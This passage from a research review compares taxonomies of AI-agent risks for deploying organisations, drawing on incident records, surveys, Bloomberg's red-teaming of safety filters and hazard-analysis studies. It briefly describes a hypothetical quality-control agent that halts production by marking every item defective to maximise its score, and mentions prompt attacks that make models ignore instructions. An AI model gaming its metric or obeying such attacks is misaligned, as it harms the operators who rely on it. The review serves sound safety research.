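The team then added 233 real cases. Of these, 222 were workplace incidents from three public databases, and 11 were failures from a study in which researchers tried to provoke live AI agents into misbehaving. The real cases made up less than 3% of the combined collection.

The new taxonomy started from one that Li and colleagues had built from incidents reported in the news. GPT-4o mini matched the generated scenarios to the existing categories, and people matched the real cases by hand. The team then looked for themes among the scenarios that did not fit and added new categories or subcategories. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories in four groups: errors by agents, risks to people, risks to organisations and risks to society.

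The category "Geopolitical and Security Risks" came only from the real cases, a few hundred records of past events. GPT-4o mini generated thousands of scenarios but none in this category, probably because the team asked it about one office task at a time.

La Malfa and colleagues also compared the words and meanings of the category definitions to check that the categories were distinct, and found little overlap. That is a reasonable check on how the definitions are written, but it can't show whether two people would put the same case in the same category. A company would need such agreement before it could combine reports from several offices.

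### Ten older frameworks

The team next looked for each of the 15 categories in ten older frameworks, including the MIT list, and recorded a full match, a partial match or no match. The table covers eight of the categories and shows how many of the ten frameworks fully matched each one.

| Category in the new taxonomy | Frameworks with a full match |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 |
| Physical risks | 7 |
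| Societal functioning risks | 7 |
| Psychological and social risks | 6 |
| Erroneous actions | 2 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 2 |
| Operational failures | 0 |
| Strategic failures | 0 |

Eight of the ten frameworks had no match of any kind for operational failures, and seven had none for strategic failures. La Malfa and colleagues describe a quality-control agent that halts production by marking every item as defective to maximise its detection score. Most of the frameworks would have no category for the lost production.

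The result depends partly on which frameworks the team chose. They took their comparison method and seven of the ten frameworks from Abercrombie and colleagues, but left out that group's own taxonomy. It has a "financial and business" type of harm, so including it would probably have given both of the empty rows at least a partial match.

The two groups also reached different results for the same frameworks. Abercrombie and colleagues found financial and business harm in five of the seven frameworks that both groups examined. La Malfa and colleagues found at least a partial match for operational failures in only two of their ten, so they must have marked it as absent from at least three of those five. Both groups could be right, because "Operational Failures" is a much narrower category. Abercrombie and colleagues' category also covers individuals who lose money, so a framework could qualify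 without mentioning businesses. Whether a hazard counts as present can therefore depend on how narrowly the person checking defines the categories.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), one of the five frameworks, comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It counts companies among the entities that AI can harm and gives damage to a company's reputation as an example of intangible harm. It has a category for financial loss and an "Other" category for new types of harm, and users can add categories of their own. A company could use the framework to record a halted production line, but would have to write its own category for that specific harm.

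### Harm to the organisation and harm to the public

Some of the ten lists probably omit organisations' losses on purpose, because they were written to protect the public. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. They drew on 172 papers and frameworks, and were especially concerned with communities that already face exclusion. Their definition covers harm to a company's staff and customers but not a fall in its revenue, because a company has no lived experiences. Abercrombie and colleagues still counted this taxonomy as covering financial harm, presumably because it includes people who are denied money or opportunities.

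*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* has a different purpose but a similar effect. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues took 314 risk categories from eight government policies and 16 policies written by AI developers, concentrating on uses of AI that these policies restrict or forbid. A developer can forbid its customers to write malware or give unlicensed medical advice, but losing money when the model fails is not a use it could forbid. The taxonomy's "Operational Misuses" category covers uses such as automated decisions and advice in heavily regulated industries, not operational failures.

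Other frameworks among the ten have narrow subjects, such as speech generators or risks to society as a whole. A factory's lost production, for example, is outside the scope of a taxonomy of voice cloning.

Authors may also have thought that organisations' losses were already well covered. Abercrombie and colleagues say that traditional taxonomies focus on harm to organisations and nations, and they wanted to include individuals, society and the environment too. Companies already keep registers of ordinary business risks, and a new list of harms to the public can supplement those registers without repeating them.

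Guidance written for organisations includes their losses. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names organisations among those that AI can harm. Its examples include damage to business operations and loss of money or reputation. It is more a guide to managing risk than a taxonomy, and La Malfa and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. NIST advises companies to manage AI risks together with their other business risks. It also warns that deployers may not realise that their use of a system carries different risks from those the developer saw.

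The difference in purpose explains much of the gap, which matters mainly when a company uses a public list as its only checklist. The two kinds of harm often come from the same event. If an agent stopped a hospital's booking system, the hospital would lose money and its patients would miss treatment. A hospital using a list that covers only harm to patients could record the injuries, but would not be prompted to prepare for the disruption.

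Only two of the ten frameworks fully matched "Erroneous Actions", the category for agents that misread a situation, give bad advice or carry out a task wrongly. The public purpose of these lists doesn't explain the low score, because such errors can injure a patient as easily as cost a company money. La Malfa and colleagues say the other frameworks treat these errors as general inaccuracy in a model. If so, those lists include the hazard, but in a category that is too coarse.

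### Twenty-six workers and three taxonomies

The 26 workers who tested the taxonomies came from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance, and all used AI daily. Each worker sorted five scenarios using the new taxonomy, Li and colleagues' taxonomy and the MIT list. The team hid the taxonomies' names and varied their order. The scenarios came from a mix of generated and real cases that the team had held back when building the new taxonomy.

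| Taxonomy | Main categories | Risks that found a category | "No good fit" answers out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | 15 | 97.7% | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | 96.2% | 5 |
| MIT list | 7 | 96.9% | 4 |

The best and worst results differ by two answers. A success means only that the worker chose some category, whether or not the choice was correct or a colleague would have agreed.

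Workers should have rejected the older lists more often if those lists had no place for operational and strategic failures. These two categories make up 12.4% of the generated scenarios, so if the test had the same mix, about 16 of its 130 risks belonged to them. Workers answered "no good fit" for the MIT list only four times across every kind of risk, so they must have found a category on it for most of those 16.

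Many probably went into "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which received about 68 of the 130 MIT classifications (52%). A halted production line fits there because an AI system failed, although the label doesn't mention production. A family doctor who classified a scenario about a wrong prescription complained that the MIT list "emphasized the technical AI failure rather than the medical risk to patients". A financial analyst had a similar problem with Li and colleagues' "Financial & Business" category, which covered lost productivity only indirectly.

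So the test suggests that broad categories are a bigger problem than missing ones. A category like "failures" can correctly include three different hazards without helping a deployer decide what to do about any of them. If an agent misreads an order, the company needs better checks on the agent's inputs. If it gives confident but wrong advice, the company needs a reviewer with enough time to challenge it. If it can halt production, the factory needs a way to carry on by hand.

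The 52% figure makes the MIT list look worse than it is, because it refers to the list's seven broad domains, and a list with fewer categories will usually have more cases in each. If La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy had only its four main groups, the group for agents' errors would hold 43% of their generated scenarios. The MIT subdomains are more specific, but they would probably not separate these cases well either, since most mistakes by agents would fall under "Lack of capability or robustness".

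Workers also rated how easy each taxonomy was to use, from 1 to 7. The new taxonomy averaged 5.75 and Li and colleagues' averaged 5.46. The gap was a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.20), which is a small effect by the usual convention. La Malfa and colleagues report that workers preferred the new taxonomy in 64% of comparisons, but that figure leaves out ties. The new taxonomy won 54 of the 130 comparisons (42%), lost 30 and tied 46.

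Even this small advantage is uncertain. La Malfa and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 2.23 and a *p*-value of 0.027, but their calculation treats the 130 comparisons as independent when they came from only 26 people. A worker who found one layout confusing would probably mark it down all five times. A standard correction is:

adjusted *t* = *t* ÷ √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of comparisons per worker (five), and *ρ* measures how similar one worker's comparisons are. The results would stay the same if *ρ* were 0, but if it were 0.2, *t* would fall to 1.66 and the *p*-value would rise to about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

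The test also favoured the new taxonomy, because the same team built it, produced many of the test scenarios and ran the comparison. The team had extended Li and colleagues' taxonomy wherever scenarios from the same generator did not fit, so the extended version was likely to do at least slightly better on more scenarios of that kind. Cases from companies that had no part in the work would be a fairer test.

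La Malfa and colleagues left the MIT list out of the head-to-head comparison because its catch-all category made it "look easy to use". The reasoning is sound, but it also means that ease of use is weak evidence of whether either of the other two taxonomies would help a company prevent anything.

### Skill loss and agents' errors

"Erroneous Actions" is the largest category of generated scenarios, at 30.6%, followed by "Capability Erosion", at 21.3%. Capability Erosion covers workers who lose their skills or, more often, stop questioning and checking what the agent produces. In 97% of its scenarios, the agent helps a worker rather than replacing one. Automation accounts for most scenarios in which the organisation itself suffers a loss, including 91% of those about financial loss and 83.5% of those about operational failures. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that keeping a person involved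 does not by itself make an agent safe.

There are good reasons besides the scenarios to believe this. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation, warned in 1983 that when a machine usually does the work, people get less practice at the skills they will need in an emergency. A company could reasonably add skill loss to its list of risks for that reason alone, even though incident records rarely show it.

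The percentages are much weaker evidence, because they describe what one model produced from one prompt. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages do not estimate how often these risks occur in real workplaces. The prompt explicitly asked for risks in the interaction between agents and people, which probably helps explain why many scenarios were about that interaction. The same model assigned the severity labels, including the "high" or "critical" ratings for 88% of erroneous actions.

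La Malfa and colleagues sometimes claim more than these data support. They say that erroneous actions happen "between the agent and the human, not inside the model itself". GPT-4o mini assigned 45% of these scenarios to the agent's technical capability, nearly as many as the 51% it assigned to human interaction. If an agent misreads a patient's record, the agent is at fault even if a nurse should have noticed the mistake.

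Other sources give very different proportions. Fabricated information appears in 0.7% of the generated scenarios, but hallucination contributed to 11% of Li and colleagues' news incidents. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Job losses make up only 1% of the scenarios. The Stanford SALT Lab, which selected the O*NET tasks, asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about having agents automate their work. Their most prominent concern was lack of trust (45%), followed by fear of being replaced (23%). Workers asked about automation naturally think of replacement, but a prompt about a single task is likely to miss it because people usually lose their jobs when a machine takes over many of their tasks. Neither the 1% nor the 23% measures how many people agents have replaced. Researchers would need records from the organisations that run agents to find out how often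 the agents cause job losses, halt work or lose money.

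## Hazards reported by organisations that run AI systems

Companies that run AI systems usually log what goes wrong, but they seldom let outsiders read the logs. Researchers have come closest to seeing these logs by studying one supplier's incident records, testing a financial company's own list of risks, and questioning people who build or use AI at work. Much of what they found is ordinary malfunction, in which systems stop, slow down or perform badly. The MIT list includes malfunction, but the category is too broad to help deployers much, and the list omits some hazards that arise from a firm's legal duties.

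### Microsoft's incident records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The incidents came from services such as Azure OpenAI, through which other companies rent OpenAI's models. Microsoft is the supplier of these services. A hospital that builds a chatbot on one of them is a deployer, and its chatbot stops working if the service goes down.

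Chen and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of records to study how staff detect and repair failures. They read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand to find out what had failed and why, and gave each incident a main symptom. Two people labelled the incidents separately and agreed closely, although the published agreement scores come from their best round of labelling. The table shows each symptom with the MIT subdomain that seems closest to it.

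| What failed | Share of severe incidents | Closest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or unavailable service | 49.8% | 7.3, Lack of capability or robustness |
| Failure to deploy a model or its computing resources | 35.7% | 7.3, Lack of capability or robustness |
| Poor or invalid output | 10.7% | 7.3, or 3.1, False or misleading information |
| Faulty content filter | 3.8% | 1.2, Exposure to toxic content |

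The first two rows make up 85.5% of the severe incidents. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that "fail to perform reliably", so a generous coder could put all of these incidents there. But its description is mostly about how well a system works while it is running, so a stricter coder might say that no subdomain fits. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that asked experts to rate the MIT risks, took the generous view. Commenting on 7.3, the participant called deployers "extremely vulnerable" because they depend on AI developers and infrastructure providers. La Malfa and colleagues' category "Operational Failures" is a better match, but none of the ten older frameworks they examined has a full equivalent.

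Microsoft's AI services failed somewhat differently from its other cloud services. This weakens an objection that people who write these lists could reasonably make, that an outage is not really an AI risk and any competent IT department plans for one. Customers and engineers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% for other services. The monitors also raised more false alarms for the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Software can easily measure response time, but users were often the ones who noticed that the answers had become poor, so a deployer can't assume that its supplier will notice a problem first.

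Repairs to the AI services took 72% longer on average than repairs to other services (1.12 units of time compared with 0.65). Company policy kept Chen and colleagues from publishing the real times, so the length of a unit is unknown. Repairs to the AI services took longer at every level of severity and for every type of repair. This may be partly because the services were new, since nearly half were still in development or preview. The records are almost three years old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

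Most of the causes were common to any large computer system. Infrastructure faults caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, wrong settings 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customers' misuse of the service 14.1%, and operators' mistakes 12.7%. Some of these faults can look like a failure of the model. For example, a worn-out processor can make a model produce gibberish, and a deployer who sees it may switch models when the supplier only needs to replace a chip.

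*WhatsCode* (2025) reports four main kinds of failure in WhatsApp's own incidents with AI-written code: misread context, subtle errors of logic, unintended side effects and invented solutions. Such code can pass the usual checks and fail only under particular conditions once it is running. Someone classifying these failures with the MIT list would probably put all four under 7.3, alongside Microsoft's outages. But WhatsApp needs more thorough tests, whereas a company that fears an outage needs a second supplier or a way to work without the AI.

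### What people who build agents find hardest

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build AI agents what gave them the most trouble. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. They based their main results on the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot.

The survey asked people to rank five kinds of challenge. Of the 29 who answered, 11 (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first, 5 (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and 1 (3%) chose transparency and governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to using agents. However, with so few answers, a 95% confidence interval for the 38% runs from about 23% to 56%.

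The top category is also very broad, covering reliability, speed, the ability to serve more users, and memory and energy use. Someone whose agent gives wrong answers and someone whose agent is too slow would both choose it, so the survey has much the same weakness as subdomain 7.3.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no standard set of test questions with known answers. Seven had too few tests for their own tasks and relied on experts to check the agent's work while the teams wrote more tests. Five found that mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex. The lack of a quick way to check answers was a hazard for one team that automated insurance work, because it sometimes learned of an error only after the error had caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

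Suppliers' model updates were another problem. Seventeen of the teams used other companies' models, and a new version could break an agent whose instructions suited the old one, so some teams kept an old model running beside the new one. Reddit users have made similar complaints about updates.

Few of the teams ranked security as their biggest challenge, but many had limited what their agents could do and so had little reason to. Some let an agent read data but not change anything, and others tested its work in a copy of the real system. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served only the company's own employees. Because the ranking covers the problems that still slow teams down, it isn't evidence that agents are secure, and it doesn't identify which hazards would do the most damage if teams removed the limits. The study also ended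 before complaints about agents rose steeply on Reddit in early 2026, and companies may have given their agents more freedom since.

### The argument that risk lists assume AI works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that scholars and policymakers paid too little attention to AI systems that don't work. One of their examples is MIDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear the charges.

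Raji and colleagues thought that many familiar worries about AI rested on the assumption that the technology worked. People who worry about misuse assume that a tool works well enough to be dangerous. Fairness researchers often look for the best compromise between fairness and accuracy, which makes sense only if the system was accurate to begin with. An explanation can help a rejected applicant do better next time only if the system had a sound reason for the rejection. They argued that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, so nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its harms.

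To show how often this happens, they collected 283 failures from the AIAAIC repository and sorted them into four groups:

- tasks that no AI system could do, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal;
- mistakes in design or engineering;
- failures that appear after release, for example when conditions change;
- false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

They set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure, which were the largest group of causes in Microsoft's records.

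The argument was largely right about the lists available in 2022. That year's taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues had no place for many technical failures, so Slattery and colleagues added a domain for them when they built the MIT list. By April 2025, however, more than half of the frameworks in the repository mentioned malfunction, and policymakers mention it too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, and found that subdomain 7.3 was among the five that the most documents covered.

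The evidence that researchers underweight malfunction is stronger. Malfunction makes up a much larger share of incidents than of researchers' entries, both in the records that Rao and colleagues used and in Zhang and colleagues' news collection. The AI Incident Database lists 253 incidents under subdomain 7.3, more than under any other. Fraud is second, with 193.

A single checklist entry on malfunction is not enough if buyers need to respond differently to different failures. If no system could do the task, the company should not buy one. If the product has a bug, the supplier can repair it. If the supplier exaggerated, the company may have a claim under its contract. Raji and colleagues' four groups separate these cases, but subdomain 7.3 of the MIT list combines them. The list also has no subdomain for suppliers who overstate what their products can do, a hazard that mainly affects deployers.

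Large companies still seem to say little publicly about AI malfunction. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies to see which of the 24 MIT risks they acknowledged. Of the top 100, 96 were deployers. More companies acknowledged discrimination (41%) than any other risk, while 18% acknowledged a lack of capability or robustness. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 18.5% acknowledged discrimination and 3.6% a lack of capability or robustness. The study searched for passages with AI keywords, so it would have missed faults in AI systems that some companies may regard as ordinary product defects and describe without using the word "AI".

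One part of the 2022 argument is now out of date. Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature", but OpenAI has since disclosed cases of its own agents misbehaving. Deployers now have to prepare both for systems that can't do the job and for systems capable enough to do things nobody asked for.

### When a working system breaks the rules

A chatbot can also create regulatory problems for a company by giving a good answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Should I buy SPY today?", which asks about a fund that tracks US share prices. A general-purpose chatbot might reply with sensible advice and a disclaimer, but an investment firm has to make sure that its recommendations suit the client and have a reasonable basis. A software supplier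 may itself come under direct regulation if its product starts to act like an adviser.

Gehrmann and colleagues work at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms. They wrote a list of 14 risk categories for investment firms, brokers and the companies that supply their technology:

- *Information:* confidential disclosure, personally identifiable information, defamation and counterfactual narratives (answers based on a false premise).
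- *Financial conduct:* "financial services impartiality", which covers advice and help with transactions, and "financial services misconduct", which covers insider information, market manipulation and bribery.
- *Unsuitable content:* discrimination, offensive language, non-financial advice, irrelevance, and "social media headline risk", which covers subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm.
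- *Attacks:* attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.
- *Local rules:* risks specific to a country or a product.

Bloomberg lists its categories alphabetically, and the grouping here is only for convenience. About half of the categories have clear counterparts in the MIT list, but Impartiality does not. "False or misleading information" would apply only if the advice were wrong, and "Governance failure" covers weak regulation, not a firm that breaks a rule. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* comes closer, because its "Operational Misuses" category includes advice in heavily regulated industries. Irrelevance is also missing from the MIT list, perhaps because a broker's chatbot doesn't harm anyone by giving off-topic answers.

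Although the Bloomberg list comes from a company in the industry, Gehrmann and colleagues built it top-down, from financial rules and earlier AI safety research rather than from a record of what had gone wrong. They also chose to cover harmful content and leave out quality problems, such as unreliable answers. A firm that used only this list would not be prompted to plan for an outage or an agent that makes mistakes.

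### Testing general safety filters on financial risks

Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether four general-purpose filters (AEGIS, ShieldGemma and two versions of Llama Guard) would protect a financial firm. Each filter is a language model that classifies a question or an answer as safe or unsafe. Their developers had trained them on general lists of hazards, such as violence, hate speech and sexual content.

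The test material came from four events at which staff with backgrounds in security, AI and finance tried to make Bloomberg's systems misbehave. In most cases at least three trained people labelled each question and answer. The labellers judged 5,898 of 10,400 questions and 772 of 7,340 answers to be unsafe. The team ran each filter first with its normal instructions and then with instructions that included Bloomberg's categories. They also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block.

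| Filter | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe answers caught | Unsafe questions caught with Bloomberg's categories added | Ordinary questions blocked with Bloomberg's categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 35% | 32.8% |

With their normal instructions, the filters missed at least 78% of the unsafe questions. Describing the missing hazards to the filters mostly did not help. ShieldGemma improved the most, but it also blocked about a third of the ordinary questions, which would make it useless at work. Even a much lower rate can be too high. If one question in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that blocks 1% of legitimate questions will stop about 100 of them for each malicious one it could catch.

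Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that general risk lists leave a "safety gap" in specialised fields. The results for individual categories suggest that the lists account for only part of this gap.

| Category | Unsafe questions caught, worst to best filter | Best result with Bloomberg's categories added |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services impartiality | 0–32% | 73% |
| Confidential disclosure | 1–14% | 24% |
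| Personally identifiable information | 0–41% | 41% |
| Financial services misconduct | 16–43% | 56% |
| Social media headline risk | 23–46% | 49% |

The last row matters most because it covers the subjects that the filters' makers had in mind. Even on these subjects, the best filter with its normal instructions missed more than half of the unsafe questions. Some of the questions were subtle, and definitions of the category vary, but the filters also failed on obvious examples. So adding a hazard to a filter's list does not guarantee that the filter will find it.

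The experiment also can't show what Bloomberg's own list lacks, because the people attacking the systems were trained on that list and the people labelling the results used it. Filters have probably improved since the study appeared in April 2025, so a company should test current ones on its own questions before relying on these percentages.

### Different jobs, different hazards

The hazards that a company reports depend on which of its employees answer. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, held seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers in October and November 2023. The participants included engineers, product managers, designers, writers, publicists and policy analysts. The researchers, who work at Google, asked them about AI that seems human, and drew six hazards from the discussions:

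- extra work to manage the AI;
- misplaced trust in its answers;
- fake content that people believe;
- worse experiences for users and weaker human contact;
- differences in how well people understand AI;
- the replacement of workers.

Most of these hazards fit somewhere in the MIT list. Extra work fits least well. The subdomain on declining job quality could include it, but a manager who saw that heading would probably not think of the hours staff spend checking a chatbot's output. Several participants said their employers had pushed them to use AI without giving them rules for using it. One writer started a new job and found colleagues using ChatGPT to write for the company's website with no guidelines.

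Only three of the 30 participants were policy analysts, but policy workers made 27 of the 35 comments about abuse and fraud. One had left a transport start-up because fraudsters were using AI to forge identity documents faster than the company could respond. Writers and publicists talked more about factual errors that could embarrass a brand, such as an article on how to clean a disposable microwave filter. Engineers worried about accuracy for its own sake. One described a generated Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run.

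With so few people in each job, the exact proportions mean little, but the pattern makes sense. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers usually design the tests for AI systems, so a company may never test for hazards that only its fraud team or its publicists would recognise. The pattern may also help explain why so few people in Pan and colleagues' survey put governance first. Most of those who gave their role had technical jobs, and a survey of the same companies' lawyers could easily have produced a different ranking.

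### Secrecy, memory and who takes part

All of this evidence came through companies that had reasons to be careful about what they disclosed. Microsoft withheld the number of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its AI services failed per customer or per request. Pan and colleagues promised confidentiality and published only anonymous or combined results. Díaz and colleagues asked participants not to reveal anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and could not trace risks to the particular decisions that created them. A hazard may be missing from these studies because it is rare or because companies would not discuss it.

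Interviews and surveys also depend on memory. Microsoft's engineers wrote notes while handling each incident, but the agent builders had to recall months of work. A dramatic failure is easier to remember than a small error that happens every day. Past experience can also steer people towards familiar hazards. The policy analysts in the focus groups expected AI to increase fraud partly because they remembered what happened when easy hacking tools and phone apps for editing documents appeared. They may well be right, but relying on precedent would not help them anticipate a hazard that has none. Neither study checked participants' accounts against company records. Pan and colleagues are planning direct audits of systems, which could allow such a check.

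The participants are not typical either. Pan and colleagues found them through their own contacts and at events for agent builders, and some companies did not allow staff to talk. The main results cover only agents in production or in a pilot, so they would leave out a company that abandoned an agent after an expensive mistake, although its experience might be the most useful. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams built agents for other businesses, so much of the evidence comes from suppliers. None of these studies asked an ordinary deployer, such as a hospital or an airline that had bought a finished product, to list everything that had gone wrong.

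### Losses to the company and harm to outsiders

Organisations also tend to notice the losses they bear themselves. The best measurement comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who searched companies' securities filings for the types of risk behind 1,901 incidents. The filings covered 67% of the system failures, either before or after the incident, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms (disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power).

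In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of risk but not the second. Alphabet can lose customers over an offensive chatbot, whereas the news sites bore most of the loss from the search changes.

The gap is too large to be a coincidence. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to estimate how often companies would have disclosed the relevant risk in advance if disclosure were unrelated to the kind of harm. The estimates were 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, while the actual rates were 62% and 1%. Even when filings did mention an AI failure, they often described only the company as the victim, as they did for 245 of the 383 disclosed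 incidents involving system safety and failures.

The 67% is much higher than the 18% of companies that acknowledged a lack of capability in Saeri and colleagues' study, but Allmendinger and colleagues counted incidents rather than companies. Eight companies, including Alphabet and Tesla, account for 87% of the incidents whose risk type appeared in filings. A few large technology companies can therefore disclose these risks often while most large companies don't mention them. Allmendinger and colleagues also include false information and security weaknesses in their category of system failures.

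Securities filings somewhat exaggerate companies' focus on risks to themselves, because the law asks them to tell investors about risks to their investment. When Díaz and colleagues asked interviewees about society as well as work, the interviewees mentioned children who trust chatbots too much and people who are easy targets for scams. But companies that choose what to report may well concentrate on themselves. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, participants most often reported incidents in which staff uploaded the organisation's material to public AI tools. The staff mostly meant well, and some organisations had not yet seen enough harm to justify a ban.

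Many public risk lists leave out a company's lost production, while companies' own reports often leave out the people their systems harm. A company could reduce the second problem by asking staff separately who outside the organisation might be hurt, but it would still not know how many hazards they had failed to mention. Allmendinger and colleagues checked companies' earlier filings against later incidents, but none of the interview, survey or focus-group studies compared what people named with what later went wrong. Safety researchers have made such comparisons in chemical plants and hospitals.

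## How much hazard workshops miss in chemical plants and hospitals

Chemical companies and hospitals hold workshops to list what could go wrong in a process before it hurts anyone. Researchers have compared some of these lists with incident reports, the results of other methods, or a second team's list. In most comparisons, the workshop had missed at least a third of what the other source contained. The teams were studying a single plant or clinic they knew well, while an AI risk taxonomy covers a whole technology, so the percentages don't apply to AI taxonomies. But the studies show that capable people can leave out a lot even when they follow a systematic method.

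### HAZOP

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, in the 1960s. A leader takes a team from several disciplines through a diagram of the plant, using guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to suggest how each part could depart from normal operation. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, describe how they used the method on a Danish unit that separated methanol from another chemical:

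1. They numbered every part of the plant that could hold material, such as a tank, a pump or a section of pipe.
2. For each part, they went through a list of deviations, such as no flow, reverse flow, or a temperature that was too high or too low.
3. They wrote down the possible causes and consequences of each deviation.
4. They agreed on a solution or made one person responsible for finding one.

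The unit had a condenser, which cooled vapour into liquid. If its temperature fell too low, the product could freeze and block it, and pressure would build up behind the blockage. The team thought of this but didn't consider it serious, because they expected the cooling water to stay above the product's freezing point, and a safety disc would burst before the pressure became dangerous. Once the unit was running, the water was sometimes colder than they had expected, and freezing was more frequent.

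In principle, the guide words can prompt a team to consider almost every deviation. But Rushton, Gowers and colleagues note in *Hazard and operability study of offshore installations* that the team may still miss a cause or a consequence, and that people can get bored because the method is repetitive and so suggest fewer of them.

### FMEA

FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, starts from the steps of a process or the components of a machine. As Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain, a hospital team chooses a high-risk process, draws it as a flowchart, and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which the team uses to decide what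 to fix first:

risk priority number = severity × probability × difficulty of detection

The table shows three of the 36 failures that a team at a UK cancer centre listed for lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*).

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
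| Coaching a patient's breathing when there is no need | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Overriding a failed dose check | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 |
| Treating the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

Treating the wrong patient has the highest possible severity, but it ranked 31st of the 36 failures. Shebl and colleagues argue that multiplying the scores is invalid, because they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets the same product as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, although the second is much more severe. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend keeping the three scores separate, with severity first.

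The scores also vary between people. When members of the radiotherapy team first scored 34 failures individually, they differed by more than five points on at least one score for half of the failures. The rankings are therefore poor evidence of which hazards a team has underweighted. It is easier to check whether the team listed a hazard at all.

### What accidents reveal about chemical plants

Mark Kaszniak of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the chemical industry, searched the board's reports for failures of hazard analysis. Kaszniak concluded in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) that companies' misuse of hazard analysis methods left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". Park's thesis, *Data-based semi-automatic hazard identification for more comprehensive identification of hazardous scenarios* (2017), gives the counts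 from Kaszniak's 2010 analysis. Of 46 reports published between 1998 and 2008, 21 involved hazard analysis. In nine of these, the company had not done a hazard analysis. In eight, the analysis had not used lessons from past incidents, and in four, the team had not thought the accident scenario credible.

The board's findings pointed to a flawed analysis in only 12 of the 46 reports, and in eight of those 12, the useful information was already in somebody's records. These teams needed better access to past incidents more than they needed more imagination. *PHAs common misses significant risks*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, still includes poor documentation of previous incidents among ten common faults.

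We can't estimate from these counts what share of hazards a typical analysis finds, because a sample of accidents excludes the ones that analysis prevented. Suppose a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards, and the company deals with those 90. Each missed hazard has a 20% chance of causing an accident, and each of the others has a 1% chance. We would expect 2 accidents from the 10 missed hazards and 0.9 from the other 90, so about 70% of the accidents would involve a missed hazard, although the team missed only 10% of the hazards.

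### The claim that workshops find half the scenarios

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, say that when researchers check after an incident whether an analysis had predicted it, they commonly find that it had identified only half of the important scenarios. A likely source is Suokas and Pyy (1988), *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They tested four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, against descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. The overall identification rate was 55%.

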